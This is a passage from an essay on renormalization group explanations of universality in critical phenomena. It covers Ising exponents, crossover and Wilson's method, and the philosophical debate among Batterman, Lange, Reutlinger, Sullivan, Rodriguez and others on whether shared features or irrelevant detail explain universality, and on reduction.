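An error of 13% in ν is good for so little work, but the other results are worse. The exact critical coupling of the triangular lattice is 0.275, so K* is 22% too high. Delamotte adds a weak magnetic field to the calculation and obtains 2.17 for δ, the exponent for how the magnetization at the critical temperature responds to a field. The exact value is 15. The same numbers imply a β of about 0.72 instead of 1/8. Delamotte reports that the results improve quickly as one keeps more couplings, but the dropped ones may not be small in total. *Renormalization group maps for Ising models in lattice gas variables* (2009) repeats an earlier warning that interactions among many spins are individually weak but so numerous that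 together they can outweigh the interactions between pairs.

One can avoid dropping couplings by simulating a large lattice and applying the majority rule to its spins. This works very well for the two-dimensional Ising model, where the exponents settle by the second step. In three dimensions, *The surprising convergence of the Monte Carlo renormalization group* (2017) finds that the majority rule converges very slowly. Its estimates of y are 1.42, 1.51 and 1.55 after one, two and three steps, and they have not settled after five. The paper's final value is about 1.591, which corresponds to ν = 0.629. Another method represents the model as a network of number arrays called tensors. *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) found that the tensor method's error seems to fall only slowly as the calculation becomes more elaborate, and that its magnetic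 exponents did not agree well with the known values. Accurate exponents require a good approximation, although the explanation of universality doesn't depend on any particular one.

### Why most details stop mattering

With many couplings, a table of slopes replaces the single slope λ, since each new coupling depends on every old one. Each step multiplies the deviation along an eigenvector of this table, which is a combination of couplings, by a fixed factor, b^y, with a different y for each combination. A combination is called relevant if y is positive, so that the deviation grows, and irrelevant if y is negative, so that it shrinks. If y is zero, the combination is marginal, and one needs a more exact calculation to tell whether the deviation slowly grows, slowly shrinks or stays constant.

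The fixed point of the three-dimensional Ising class has two relevant parameters. One is the distance from the critical temperature, with y about 1.59, and the other is the magnetic field (or, for a fluid, the pressure), with y about 2.48. Doubling the block size triples the temperature difference and multiplies the field by 5.6. All the other parameters are irrelevant and shrink, the slowest to 56% of its previous value. After ten doublings, when each block is about a thousand atoms wide, the temperature difference has grown about 60,000-fold and the slowest-shrinking parameter has fallen to about a three-hundredth of its initial value.

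The models with an infinite correlation length form a surface in the space of couplings. Heating or cooling a material moves it along a line that crosses this surface at its critical temperature. Water and a magnet cross the surface at very different places, so their critical temperatures differ. But a model on the surface stays there under renormalization, and the irrelevant differences shrink, so both models approach the same fixed point. The exponents depend only on the behavior near that point, so water and the magnet have the same exponents. All the models that approach a fixed point form its basin of attraction. Jona-Lasinio expects a universality class to be only part of a basin, since some models in the basin correspond to no natural physical system.

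No experiment is exactly at the critical temperature. A model that starts slightly off the surface first moves toward the fixed point, stays near it for many steps and then moves away along the relevant directions. In Kadanoff's earlier formula for the magnetization, M = a · m₀(bh, cε), only the constants a, b and c depend on the starting point. The constants b and c (this b is not the block size) determine how much a given field or temperature difference contributes to each relevant parameter in that material, and a converts between units of magnetization. The irrelevant parameters add small corrections. In the Ising class the largest of them falls roughly as t^0.52, so reducing it elevenfold requires measuring a hundred times closer to the critical temperature. This is one reason pure power laws appear only in a narrow range.

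The renormalization group also explains why a class depends on symmetry. If the original couplings are symmetric between up and down, a coarse-graining with the same symmetry can't produce couplings that favor one of them, so the flow stays within the set of models with that symmetry. The symmetry is less obvious in a fluid, because a liquid and its vapor are not mirror images in the way that up and down are. Theorists can absorb the leading asymmetry by redefining the temperature and pressure variables, and the remaining asymmetry is irrelevant. The symmetry that places water in the Ising class is therefore only approximate at the molecular scale and becomes nearly exact at large scales.

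The range of the forces works like any other parameter. A short-range force has a negative y at the ordinary Ising fixed point. For xenon, y is about −1, so the effect of the attraction's long tail halves each time the blocks double in size. A force that falls off too slowly with distance has a positive y and leads to a different fixed point.

The renormalization steps compare descriptions of a material at different scales and leave the material itself unchanged. Delamotte stresses that a path followed under renormalization generally doesn't correspond to any change that someone could make to a physical system. Water in a vessel, for example, keeps all its molecules throughout.

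### Crossover

A relevant parameter can determine a system's universality class even if it starts out very small. Suppose the spins of a magnet can point in any direction, but the crystal favors one axis by a thousandth of the main interaction between neighbors. On small scales the preference is negligible and the magnet behaves as if it were in the Heisenberg class. But the preference is relevant at the Heisenberg fixed point, with y about 1.8, so it more than triples each time the blocks double in size. Eventually the blocks can point only up or down along that axis, and the magnet belongs to the Ising class.

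Physicists call such a change from one class to another crossover. An experiment reveals it only if the correlations extend far enough. The preference grows somewhat faster than the temperature difference shrinks, and a rough estimate puts the change at 0.4 percent from the critical temperature. If that temperature is 100 kelvin, an experimenter who stops one degree away will measure Heisenberg exponents, while one who gets within a hundredth of a degree will measure Ising exponents. Europium oxide's membership in the Heisenberg class is likewise established only for the temperatures tested so far.

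A magnet's effective dimension can also cross over. A magnetic film a thousand atoms thick behaves as a three-dimensional magnet as long as its correlation length is much shorter than its thickness. Closer to the critical temperature, the correlations extend through the full thickness of the film. They can then grow only along the film, and the exponents become those of a two-dimensional magnet.

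The competing interactions sometimes involve the same spins on the same lattice. In *Critical phenomena for a triangular spin lattice I*, Den Nijs, Pruisken and Van Leeuwen (1976) studied up-or-down spins on a triangular lattice whose energy depends on the product of the three spins at the corners of each triangle. This model's critical point has its own exponents, which are known from Baxter and Wu's exact solution, and the renormalization results agreed with them fairly well. When Den Nijs and his colleagues added the ordinary interaction between pairs of spins, they could calculate the crossover from the triplet exponents to those of the usual magnet.

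Near Bose–Einstein condensation, the interaction between the particles of a gas is also a relevant parameter. The renormalization group distinguishes small differences that disappear on large scales from those that don't, which can't be predicted from their initial size.

### Wilson's version with waves

Blocks of spins are easy to picture but awkward to calculate with. Wilson's other version replaces the spins with a smooth field φ, roughly the local magnetization, and regards it as a sum of waves of every wavelength down to the spacing between atoms. Averaging over the shortest waves takes the place of forming blocks. A step has three parts:

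1. Average over all waves with wavelengths between the shortest one, a, and a slightly longer one, ba. This changes the couplings among the remaining waves.
2. Measure all lengths in units of ba, so that the shortest remaining wavelength is again one unit.
3. Rescale φ so that its typical variations keep the same size.

Many small steps work better than one large one because the averaging is only approximate. Delamotte explains this with a quantity that decays at a constant rate. If the rate is 0.1 per second, the fraction left after 30 seconds is e^(−3), or 0.050. The simplest approximation subtracts 0.1 for each second, which gives the absurd answer of −2. The same approximation gives 0.9^30, or 0.042, if it is applied one second at a time, each time starting from the amount left. With steps of a tenth of a second, it gives 0.049. Approximations to the renormalization group also improve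 with smaller steps.

In this version, a model in the Ising class assigns each configuration of the field a probability proportional to e^(−H), with

H = ∫ [½(∇φ)² + ½rφ² + (u/24)φ⁴] dx

The first term penalizes rapid variation from place to place. The number r follows the temperature, and u measures how strongly the waves influence one another. If u is zero, the waves are independent and the problem is easy. The result depends on the dimension of space, d. Wilson and Kogut (1974), in *The renormalization group and the e expansion*, explain how to calculate by treating ε = 4 − d as a small number, as if the dimension could vary continuously. To lowest order, and with a constant factor absorbed into u, the flow is

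du/dℓ = εu − 3u²

where ℓ is the logarithm of the scale. Above four dimensions ε is negative, so u shrinks to zero and the theories that ignore fluctuations give the right exponents. Below four dimensions a small u grows until the two terms balance at u* = ε/3. This is the fixed point of the Ising class. There, the relevant parameter for temperature has y = 2 − ε/3, so in three dimensions ν = 1/y = 0.60.

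If φ is an arrow with N components instead of a single number, the result becomes

y = 2 − ε(N + 2)/(N + 8)

This formula depends only on the dimension and the number of components. For N = 1, 2 and 3 in three dimensions it gives ν as 0.600, 0.625 and 0.647, compared with 0.630, 0.672 and 0.712 from the best calculations for the Ising, XY and Heisenberg classes. The values are somewhat low but in the right order. Adding higher powers of ε doesn't improve them indefinitely, because, as Delamotte notes, such series don't converge, and theorists need special techniques to extract accurate numbers from the series.

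H leaves out many terms that a real material would have, such as φ⁶ and φ⁸. Near four dimensions the coefficient of φ⁶ shrinks as b^(−2) and that of φ⁸ as b^(−4), so a material that has these terms and one that lacks them approach the same fixed point. In *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, Butterfield (2014) describes the same argument in particle physics, where the interactions that would make a theory mathematically unmanageable contribute less and less at lower energies. The theories that describe accelerator experiments will therefore be manageable, whatever happens at energies accelerators cannot reach.

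### What the explanation requires

The renormalization group requires a defined notion of scale. In a magnet, distance determines which spins belong in a block, and because each spin interacts mainly with its neighbors, each block interacts mainly with neighboring blocks. Independent random quantities can be grouped without a notion of distance, because any two can form a pair. If every part of a system interacts strongly and differently with every other part, there may be no way to group the parts that produces a similar system.

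The coarse-graining rule also has to preserve the right quantities. *Faithfulness of Real-Space Renormalization Group Maps* (2024) reports that for the Ising model the majority rule reproduces the correct scaling of the magnetization. Keeping only one spin from each block does not, because the correlation between two surviving spins stays the same even though they are now b times closer in the new units. At a fixed point this could hold only if correlations didn't weaken with distance, but at the critical point they do. The majority rule also has limits. *Majority Rule at Low Temperatures on the Square and Triangular Lattices* describes an argument that on a square lattice with blocks of two by two or seven by seven spins, the rule yields no well-defined set of couplings at low temperature.

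The explanation requires that repeated steps lead to a fixed point. Delamotte introduces this as a hypothesis that must be checked for each model. It fails in some models of disordered magnets, where the couplings change chaotically from one scale to the next and never settle.

Finally, the fixed point must have few relevant parameters. An experimenter has to adjust each one, or a symmetry has to hold it at zero, before the system comes near the fixed point. An ordinary fluid has two, temperature and pressure, and an experimenter can adjust both. If there were two hundred, two systems could share a fixed point and still never show the same behavior in practice, because some uncontrolled difference between them would always grow.

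Physicists can check these conditions for the Ising model by calculation and simulation, but their evidence for water is less direct. They know water's dimension, the form of its order parameter and the range of its forces, and they have measured its exponents, but they have not followed the flow all the way from the forces between water molecules to the Ising fixed point.

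## Do systems behave alike because detail is irrelevant or because they share something?

Carbon dioxide and a uniaxial magnet have the same critical exponents, and most philosophers who write about the case accept that the renormalization group explains why. They disagree about whether the exponents match because the differences between the materials don't matter or because the materials share a few features. Coarse-graining gives grounds for both answers, since it shrinks most of the differences and leaves the shared features.

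The two explanations differ partly in emphasis, but the difference matters when comparing systems that nobody knows how to coarse-grain. If shared features explain why the systems behave alike, finding those features in both may be enough. If the irrelevance of detail explains it, someone also has to show that the systems' many differences have no effect.

### Batterman's two questions

Batterman has argued since about 2000 that systems behave alike because their differences in microscopic detail are irrelevant. In his account, an explanation of universality has to show why the transition stays the same when those details change, and why the universality class depends on the dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter. An explanation of the first kind is called a robustness explanation.

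The renormalization group explains both why the differences between carbon dioxide and the magnet don't matter and why their shared dimension and symmetry do. The two systems flow to the same fixed point, while a change of dimension or symmetry leads to a different one. Batterman thinks that merely naming the two shared features explains neither. Both materials also consist of atoms, contain electrons and conserve energy, so someone who had only a list of common features couldn't pick out the ones that fix the critical exponents.

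Batterman makes a related complaint about Wilson's version of the method, which starts from a smooth field φ. Franklin has argued that this version, unlike the one with blocks of spins, explains universality. Batterman replies that it assumes what it should explain, because anyone who writes down a one-component field with only even powers of φ has already put in the symmetry and left out the molecules. Such a field describes an intermediate scale, from a few billionths to a few millionths of a meter, and physicists have to connect it to the atoms separately.

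He is partly right. Wilson's version shows that terms such as φ⁶ and φ⁸ become negligible, so it explains why many different fields have the same exponents, but it doesn't show that carbon dioxide molecules give rise to any of these fields. However, nobody has carried the block method from carbon dioxide molecules to the fixed point, and Batterman speaks of "in principle demonstrations". By his own standard, physicists have a good explanation for model magnets and a well-supported extrapolation for fluids.

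### Minimal models

The Ising model describes carbon dioxide poorly, since carbon dioxide has no lattice, and it doesn't describe a magnet very well either. Rodriguez (2021) recounts in *Idealizations and Analogies* that physicists devised the model in the 1920s to explain ferromagnetism and generally considered it a failure. Yet it gives the right exponents for both materials. Philosophers call it a minimal model, which is a highly simplified model used to explain real systems that it does not accurately describe.

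In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a minimal model explains a real system because there is a further account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike. This account shows that the details distinguishing the systems are irrelevant. They deny that the model explains the system through the few things it gets right.

Their main example is a highly simplified model of a flowing fluid called a lattice-gas automaton, which Travis McKenna describes in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defense of their view. At each step, every particle on a hexagonal lattice hops to a neighboring site, and particles that meet scatter according to fixed rules that conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. The particles don't resemble water molecules, but their momentum in a channel, averaged over many sites, follows the same parabola as that of a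 real fluid flowing smoothly through a pipe. It is zero at the walls, greatest in the middle, and three quarters of the maximum halfway between the middle and a wall.

The automaton and the fluid have three features in common: locality (particles affect only others nearby), conservation and symmetry. Batterman and Rice hold that an adequate account must also answer three questions:

1. Why does the behavior require these features?
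2. Why do the other details make no difference?
3. Why do such different systems all have these features?

The automaton's history shows why the first question is worth asking. An earlier version from the 1970s used a square lattice. Its rules were also local and conserved particles and momentum, but its flow, unlike water's, depended on the direction relative to the lattice. The hexagonal lattice has just enough symmetry to avoid this. Both lattices are symmetric, so a researcher who listed "symmetry" as a common feature would have missed why one model works and the other fails.

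According to McKenna, Batterman and Rice answer the three questions with the renormalization group. That method applies more loosely to fluids than to magnets, because physicists usually derive the fluid equations from the automaton with a different kind of averaging, which relies on the flow changing slowly from site to site.

Their second example is a 1930 model by the geneticist R. A. Fisher, which explains why so many species have about as many males as females. Elliott Sober, in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, gives two of its assumptions: mating is random, and parents differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females that together produce 600 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the average male has six offspring and the average female three. Parents who produce mostly sons will therefore have more grandchildren. If their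 offspring inherit the tendency, it spreads until the sexes are equal in number. The argument doesn't depend on the species or how it determines sex.

Rodriguez objects that no argument about sex ratios has relied on scale invariance or on mathematics comparable to the renormalization group. The objection is fair, and the example seems to better support the view that systems behave alike because they share something. Deer and beetles have similar sex ratios because they share a cause: in both, members of the rarer sex leave more offspring each. Where this cause is missing, the ratio changes. In some fig wasps, brothers compete with one another to mate with their own sisters, so mating isn't random, and mothers produce many more daughters than sons. Body size and diet don't appear in Fisher's reasoning, so we can see that they are irrelevant without coarse-graining.

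### Lange's objection

The philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2015 that if a model explains a fluid because both belong to one universality class, then membership in the class is itself a feature they share. Batterman and Rice's account is then a version of the view they reject. Membership alone also doesn't seem to explain anything, because if it did, the fluid would explain the model just as well as the model explains the fluid. Lange points out that scientists never explain the behavior of a simple model by that of a messy real system. He also rejects the demand for answers to the three questions, arguing that an explanation that cites a symmetry can still work even if it leaves open why the symmetry holds.

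McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain why many fluids and one simplified model all behave alike, so the model is part of the pattern to be explained, not their explanation of a particular fluid. Explaining that pattern requires answering the three questions. Without those answers, nobody could tell whether the automaton's parabola is more than a mathematical coincidence, or how far an engineer could rely on the automaton for other flows.

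This deals with the problem of direction but greatly reduces the model's role in the explanation. A simulation of the Ising model yields the exponent that experimenters measure in carbon dioxide, but it helps explain the measurement only in combination with the renormalization group, which gives a reason for putting the two systems in one class. Without the renormalization group, the simulation is just another case of the same exponent. A physicist who accepts the class could also estimate the Ising exponent from measurements of carbon dioxide.

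The objection that Batterman and Rice's account reduces to an appeal to shared features is harder to answer. Carbon dioxide and the magnet both flow to the Ising fixed point, and Lange can call that a common feature. But it is an unusual one, because nobody can find it by inspecting the two materials and noting a resemblance. Physicists establish it by coarse-graining, which shows that the differences between the materials shrink. Lange seems to be right that this is a common feature, and Batterman and Rice seem to be right that it consists in the shrinking of those differences.

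*Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later paper in their tradition, is more vulnerable to the objection. It argues that modelers often look for a minimal model in the same universality class as the real systems, instead of modeling causes or mechanisms that the systems share. But it defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite their physical differences. With that definition, putting carbon dioxide and the magnet in one class only repeats that they behave alike. To explain why they do, one has to define the class by something else, such as a common large-scale limit.

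### Which features do they share?

Alexander Reutlinger calls explaining similar behavior by shared properties the "commonality strategy". In *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?* (2016), he argues, contrary to Batterman, that renormalization group explanations follow this strategy. The shared properties he means are the dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter.

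For carbon dioxide and a uniaxial magnet, Rodriguez gives d = 3 and n = 1, where d is the number of spatial dimensions and n is the number of components of the order parameter. He adds that these two numbers are enough only among systems with short-range interactions, so the range of the forces matters too. Both systems must also be near a continuous transition.

Reutlinger sees nothing special in this and compares it with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of any sufficiently dilute gas. Gases of different chemical composition obey the law because they all consist of huge numbers of molecules that follow the same mechanics. If gases had different kinds of constituents, each with its own laws, the explanation would fail.

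Batterman accepts that the common features exist and asks why they are the important ones. According to Rodriguez, the two sides are partly answering different questions. A physicist can explain carbon dioxide's critical exponent ν in two steps. Its critical point has d = 3 and n = 1 with short-range forces, and every such critical point has ν = 0.630. This explanation is valid and relies on shared features, but its second step is universality itself, which it assumes and the renormalization group explains.

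The features that carbon dioxide and a magnet share are also less obvious than those that gases share. Carbon dioxide has the magnet's symmetry only approximately at the molecular scale. Their shared symmetry is therefore partly a result of the irrelevance of detail, so a defender of the commonality strategy can't simply take it as given.

It is also easy to choose the wrong features. The triplet model that Den Nijs and his colleagues studied matches the ordinary two-dimensional Ising model in its kind of spins, its dimension and its short range of interaction, but its ν is 2/3 instead of 1. The triplet model has four ordered states and the Ising model has two, so their symmetries differ. Someone who compared the individual spins would have put the two models in the same class.

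### Is the explanation causal?

Philosophers also disagree about whether the renormalization group gives a causal explanation. Batterman originally argued that it doesn't, because it leaves out the causal details. Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?* (2014), agrees that the explanation isn't causal but rejects Batterman's reason, because an explanation can leave out such details and still cite causes. Economists, for example, explain a rise in prices causally while ignoring what happens in the buyers' brains.

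Reutlinger takes a cause, in the everyday sense, to be an event or type of event that comes before its effect, where the effect depends on the cause but not vice versa. He divides the explanation into three parts. The first is the system's Hamiltonian, the function that gives its energy in every possible arrangement. It contains causal information because it describes how the system's components interact. The second is the transformation that turns one Hamiltonian into a coarser one, and the third is the flow of Hamiltonians toward the fixed point. The finer and coarser Hamiltonians describe the same fluid, so the finer one doesn't come before the coarser one or cause it. Reutlinger considers the explanation noncausal because its power comes from the transformation and the flow, which are mathematical. He adds that a causal explanation can at best show why one fluid behaves as it does, not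 why a second fluid with different mechanisms behaves the same way.

In *Universality Caused*, Sullivan accepts the same notion of cause but argues that none of this rules out a causal reading. She contrasts the case with the impossibility of dividing 23 uncut strawberries equally among three children. This is impossible because 3 doesn't go into 23, whatever strawberries are made of and whatever the laws of physics are. She says this explanation lacks a "causal tether". A coarse-grained Hamiltonian has one, because it still represents the interactions in a real fluid as the temperature changes. The explanation can be causal even though the step from the finer description to the coarser one is not an event, just as an economist's explanation can be causal even though it leaves out the buyers' brains.

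Sullivan uses balloons in an airplane to show that causal explanations can also cover several systems at once. A balloon filled with helium drifts toward the front of the cabin as the plane accelerates, and so does one filled with hydrogen. Both gases are lighter than air, and the acceleration makes the air pressure higher at the back of the cabin than at the front. This explanation is clearly causal, yet it ignores the difference between the gases. Sullivan concludes only that people who call the renormalization group noncausal still have to show why.

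Experiments on fluids and magnets partly support her. Making either material into a thin enough film changes its critical exponents, and freeing a magnet's spins to point in any direction changes them too. Changing dimension or symmetry therefore changes the result, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by calling something a cause.

But the step from these features to the value of an exponent is mathematical. The Ising model's exponents would be the same under other physical laws, just as 3 would still not divide 23 evenly. Whether carbon dioxide behaves like the Ising model near its critical point does depend on the actual laws. The strawberry puzzle also depends on some physical facts, such as strawberries not merging in the bowl, so Sullivan's contrast is less sharp than she makes it. A causal account works well for explaining why a particular sample belongs to the Ising class,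 but less well for explaining why all members of that class have the same exponents.

In *Moving Beyond Causes* (2015), Collin Rice goes further than Reutlinger and argues that some models explain without accurately representing any causes. The Ising model comes close to this when physicists use it to model carbon dioxide, which has no spins. But it still represents one thing correctly, because in both the model and the fluid, short-range forces draw like toward like and heat works against them.

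### Two kinds of analogy

Rodriguez grants part of what Lange and Reutlinger say but defends Batterman's idea that there is something distinctive here. He compares critical phenomena with two ordinary cases in physics. The particles in the ideal gas model resemble the molecules of a real gas, which he calls a constitutive analogy. A weight on a spring and an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor have only a formal analogy. The same equation describes both, with inductance in place of mass and current in place of velocity, but this doesn't imply that they consist of similar parts.

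The explanation for fluids and magnets uses both constitutive and formal analogies. It starts from a constitutive analogy between the spins of the Ising model and the atomic magnets in a uniaxial magnet, which they crudely resemble. Physicists then use the renormalization group to show that interaction strength and lattice arrangement have no effect on the exponents. They can therefore apply the result to carbon dioxide through a formal analogy, with the density difference in place of the magnetization. Pierre Curie drew this analogy in 1895, pairing density with magnetization and pressure with the magnetic field, but he had no theory of why it held. Rodriguez calls the combination an "explicative loop", because physicists use microscopic physics to justify ignoring it.

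This is why he disagrees with Lange, who thinks that the minimal model isolates the contribution of the common features. The Ising model also has interaction strengths and a lattice, and physicists need them for the calculation, even though the exponents do not depend on them. There is also no general rule for identifying the order parameter of a new system. In some alloys of two metals, the two kinds of atom alternate regularly at low temperature and mix at random at high temperature. The order parameter measures how far the arrangement is from random. These alloys also belong to the Ising class, although their order parameter has no obvious physical resemblance to magnetization or density.

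Rodriguez probably overstates how different the fluid is from the model. Kadanoff described the Ising model as boxes of high and low density, which is a crude picture of a fluid's parts, so one could start from a constitutive analogy with carbon dioxide as well. But a real fluid has no such boxes, and one would still need a reason to think they don't affect the exponents. The renormalization group supplies that reason whether one starts with the fluid or the magnet.

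### Projection and invariance

In the March 2026 preprint *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, Sticker treats omitting detail as something all description requires. Sticker uses "projection" for a description that groups many underlying states together and drops the differences within each group, which reveals a pattern. In these terms, the two sides of the dispute are describing one operation, because putting carbon dioxide and the magnet in the same group means dropping their differences and keeping what they share.

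One must then find out whether the pattern belongs to the world or only to the description. Sticker gives three tests: the pattern should survive changes of description that nobody designed to preserve it, appear in models with different structures, and support correct predictions about cases outside the data in which it was found. His example of failure is a neural network that scores well on a benchmark but does badly when the data change, because it has learned regularities of the dataset rather than of what the data describe.

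The exponents of the Ising class pass all three tests. Different coarse-graining rules lead to the same values if one carries them out accurately. Lattice simulations and the conformal bootstrap agree, and physicists can predict the exponents of a fluid that nobody has measured. (Sticker also claims that even a complete Hamiltonian for water doesn't contain the exponents, which belongs to the dispute about reduction and infinite limits.)

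Sticker considers the three tests together sufficient to establish a genuine invariant. They are good tests of whether a pattern is real, but a pattern can pass them without anyone knowing why it holds. By 1970, physicists had measured similar exponents in many materials and could guess those of others, but they still could not explain universality.

### What a claim of sameness requires

If Lange and Reutlinger are right about explanation, anyone who claims that two unlike systems behave alike in some respect has to name the shared features that produce the behavior. Finding some shared features is not enough, because any two systems have countless features in common. For a newly discovered alloy, a physicist can cite d = 3, n = 1 and short-range forces, because a well-tested rule already connects these features with the critical exponents. In a field without such a rule, the claimant would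 have to establish one.

Sullivan's causal reading suggests an experiment: find a change that alters the behavior of one system, then check whether the corresponding change has the same effect in the other. Thinning a fluid and a magnet into films, for example, has the same effect on both. This experiment doesn't require a theory of either system. On Reutlinger's noncausal reading, the two systems need not have similar causes, but anyone claiming universality has to show mathematically how the systems' different descriptions lead to the same result. Sticker's tests require less theory than Reutlinger's reading does. They could show that a similarity is more than an artifact of how someone measured or described it, without giving much reason to expect it in a third system with a different makeup.

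Following Rodriguez, someone who claims universality across AI and biological agents would have to say which quantity in one system corresponds to which quantity in the other. They would also need a reason, drawn from a detailed study of at least one of the systems, to think that its makeup doesn't affect the result. Curie matched quantities in magnets and fluids in 1895 but had no such reason.

Batterman's requirement is the most demanding. Someone making the claim must describe a range of possible systems that includes the two being compared, and show that the behavior stays the same across the differences between them. They should also identify which changes would alter the behavior. Someone who could do all this could also name the important common features, but a person can correctly name several common features without knowing whether one of the remaining differences matters.

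## Does universality prevent a microscopic explanation?

If most of a fluid's molecular details make no difference to its critical exponents, facts about molecules may seem unable to explain the exponents. Before philosophers took an interest in critical points, they used a similar argument about minds and money against reductionism, the view that the laws of higher-level sciences such as psychology follow from the laws of lower-level ones, and ultimately from physics.

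### Money, pain and jade

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, set out what it would take to reduce a law of economics to physics. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Suppose a law has the form "S₁ brings about S₂", where S₁ and S₂ are kinds of economic event. A reduction needs two physical kinds, P₁ and P₂, and three further laws:

S₁ ⇔ P₁, S₂ ⇔ P₂, P₁ → P₂

The first two are bridge laws, which link the vocabularies of the two sciences. Fodor doubted that any kind in physics matches "monetary exchange". People pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a check, and a physical description of all these events would be a long list joined by "or". A bridge law would also have to cover every possible system of money.

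A reductionist might accept the list as a physical kind. Fodor replied that such lists don't yield laws. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction produces heat, but he didn't think it was a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

Fodor still held that every payment is a physical event, and that physics can explain the mechanism by which it conforms to Gresham's law. He thought explaining such mechanisms was the main point of reduction. He denied only that economic kinds must correspond to physical kinds. He expected the same to be true of psychological and neurological kinds, partly because a machine might share an organism's psychology without having neurons.

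Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that different structures can produce pain, but thought philosophers had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. He argued that within one type of structure, each mental state has a physical counterpart. To build a machine with a psychology, engineers would need, for each mental state, a physical condition that is necessary and sufficient for it in that machine. Otherwise they couldn't control when the state occurred. So pain could reduce to one physical state in humans and another in reptiles.

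Kim compared pain in general to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who examines many pieces of jade and finds them all green has learned nothing about the color of nephrite if every piece was jadeite. If pain is also a mix of different kinds, findings about human pain don't carry over to reptiles, and there can be no general science of pain. McClamrock rejects this conclusion, which would undermine a common assumption in cognitive science, in *Emergence Unscathed*.

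Critical exponents show that physical differences alone don't prevent findings about one substance from being evidence about another. Carbon dioxide and iron difluoride differ at least as much as jadeite and nephrite, yet the critical exponent of one is excellent evidence about that of the other. Kim could reply that physicists know why this is so, and that nobody has a comparable reason to generalize about pain across physically different organisms.

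### Batterman and Morrison's case

Batterman thinks universality strengthens the argument against reduction. Kim-style reductions, one for each kind of material, would not explain why such different materials behave alike. The renormalization group explains this, but Batterman denies that it does so by deriving the behavior from the bottom up. *Universality Reduced* (Franklin 2019) quotes a passage in which he stresses that a critical fixed point must have an infinite correlation length. Only an infinitely large system could have one, but a vessel of carbon dioxide contains finitely many molecules.

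Batterman accepts that fluids consist of molecules and that the fundamental theory describes them correctly, but he claims that this theory can't explain universality. Margaret Morrison goes further. According to *Taking Reductionism to the Limit* (Saatsi and Reutlinger, 2017), she holds that the renormalization group is the only possible way to explain universality, and that what happens in a finite system is in many ways irrelevant. She also regards the method as a source of physical information, not only a way of calculating.

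For Batterman and Morrison, the obstacle is a precise piece of mathematics that seems to describe something no real material can be, whereas for Fodor it was a disorderly list of physical descriptions.

### Butterfield's reply

Butterfield agrees that universality is multiple realizability, but he thinks neither threatens reduction. Following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, he takes reducing a theory to mean deducing it from another theory using suitable definitions. The definitions can use advanced mathematics, including limits, and the deduction may yield only a close approximation to the theory being reduced. On multiple realizability, he relies on Sober (1999), who criticized the argument that multiple realizability refutes two reductionist claims: that physics can explain every individual event a higher-level science can explain, and that physics can explain every higher-level law.

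Nagel added the restriction, which Butterfield accepts, that a definition mustn't be a million pages long or consist of a very mixed list. This may let Fodor's objection back in for money. But a single mathematical condition, that the model flows to the Ising fixed point, picks out the members of the Ising class, so the class is not just a list of materials. One can apply this condition to any microscopic model for which the calculation is possible. Universality therefore looks like an easier case for the reductionist than money.

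Batterman has conceded that Nagel's account probably works when the limit is smooth. His remaining objection concerns singular limits, in which a quantity that is smooth at every finite size develops a break or becomes infinite at infinite size. Butterfield replies that a weaker form of the new behavior already appears in finite systems, as one can check on a magnet, and that this weaker form is what physically exists.

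### Finite magnets

A magnet with N spins, each up or down, has 2^N possible arrangements. Its thermodynamic properties follow from the sum of e^(−E/T) over all of them, where E is the energy of each arrangement and T is the temperature in suitable units. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so a finite sum of them does too, and so do the properties derived from it. A finite magnet therefore never has a perfectly sharp transition. With no external field, its magnetization averages to zero at every temperature because up and down are equally likely, although a large, cold magnet would take too long to reverse for anyone to see it happen.

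The rule M ~ (Tc − T)^β is thus exact only for an infinite magnet. A real one departs from it when the correlation length ξ becomes as large as the sample. If the sample is L wide, setting ξ = a t^(−ν) equal to L gives the relative distance from Tc at which this happens:

t = (L/a)^(−1/ν)

Physicists call the effect finite-size rounding. The table gives rough values for an Ising magnet with ν = 0.630, a critical temperature of 100 kelvin and a = 0.3 nanometers, about the distance between atoms.

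| Width in atoms | Width | Distance from Tc at which rounding sets in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 nanometers | 2.6 degrees |
| 100 | 30 nanometers | 0.07 degrees |
| 10,000 | 3 micrometers | 45 millionths of a degree |
| 10 million | 3 millimeters | 0.8 billionths of a degree |

The rounding is never noticeable in a three-millimeter crystal, because impurities and uneven temperature blur the transition much sooner. It is measurable in smaller samples, and Lipa's group saw it on another shuttle flight in 1997, in helium confined to gaps 57 micrometers wide.

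The infinite values are also approximations. A magnet's susceptibility, which measures how strongly it responds to a weak field, goes to infinity at Tc in the theory. In a finite magnet it reaches a finite peak, whose height grows roughly as L^1.96, where L is the magnet's width. A lattice 100 spins wide has a peak about 90 times as high as one 10 spins wide.

Physicists can, however, work out critical exponents from how the peaks of small simulated lattices grow, because the power 1.96 is itself a ratio of two such exponents. The way the peak rounds off is also universal among samples with the same shape and the same conditions at their edges. This is hard to reconcile with Morrison's remark about finite systems. Only the infinite magnet has a perfectly sharp transition, an infinite peak and unlimited correlations, but the shared power law that needed explaining appears in finite samples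 over a wide range of temperatures.

### Is the fixed point part of the explanation?

An antireductionist can accept all this and still point out that the explanation uses a fixed point, which no finite system reaches. According to the philosopher John Norton, a limit might provide either an idealization, which is a second, fictitious system such as an infinite magnet, or an approximation, which is only an inexact description of the real system. A property can have a limit even when no limiting system exists. For example, the ratio of a cube's surface to its volume goes to zero as the cube grows, but there is no infinite cube for which it is zero. Norton regards fixed points as approximations, mere "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties".

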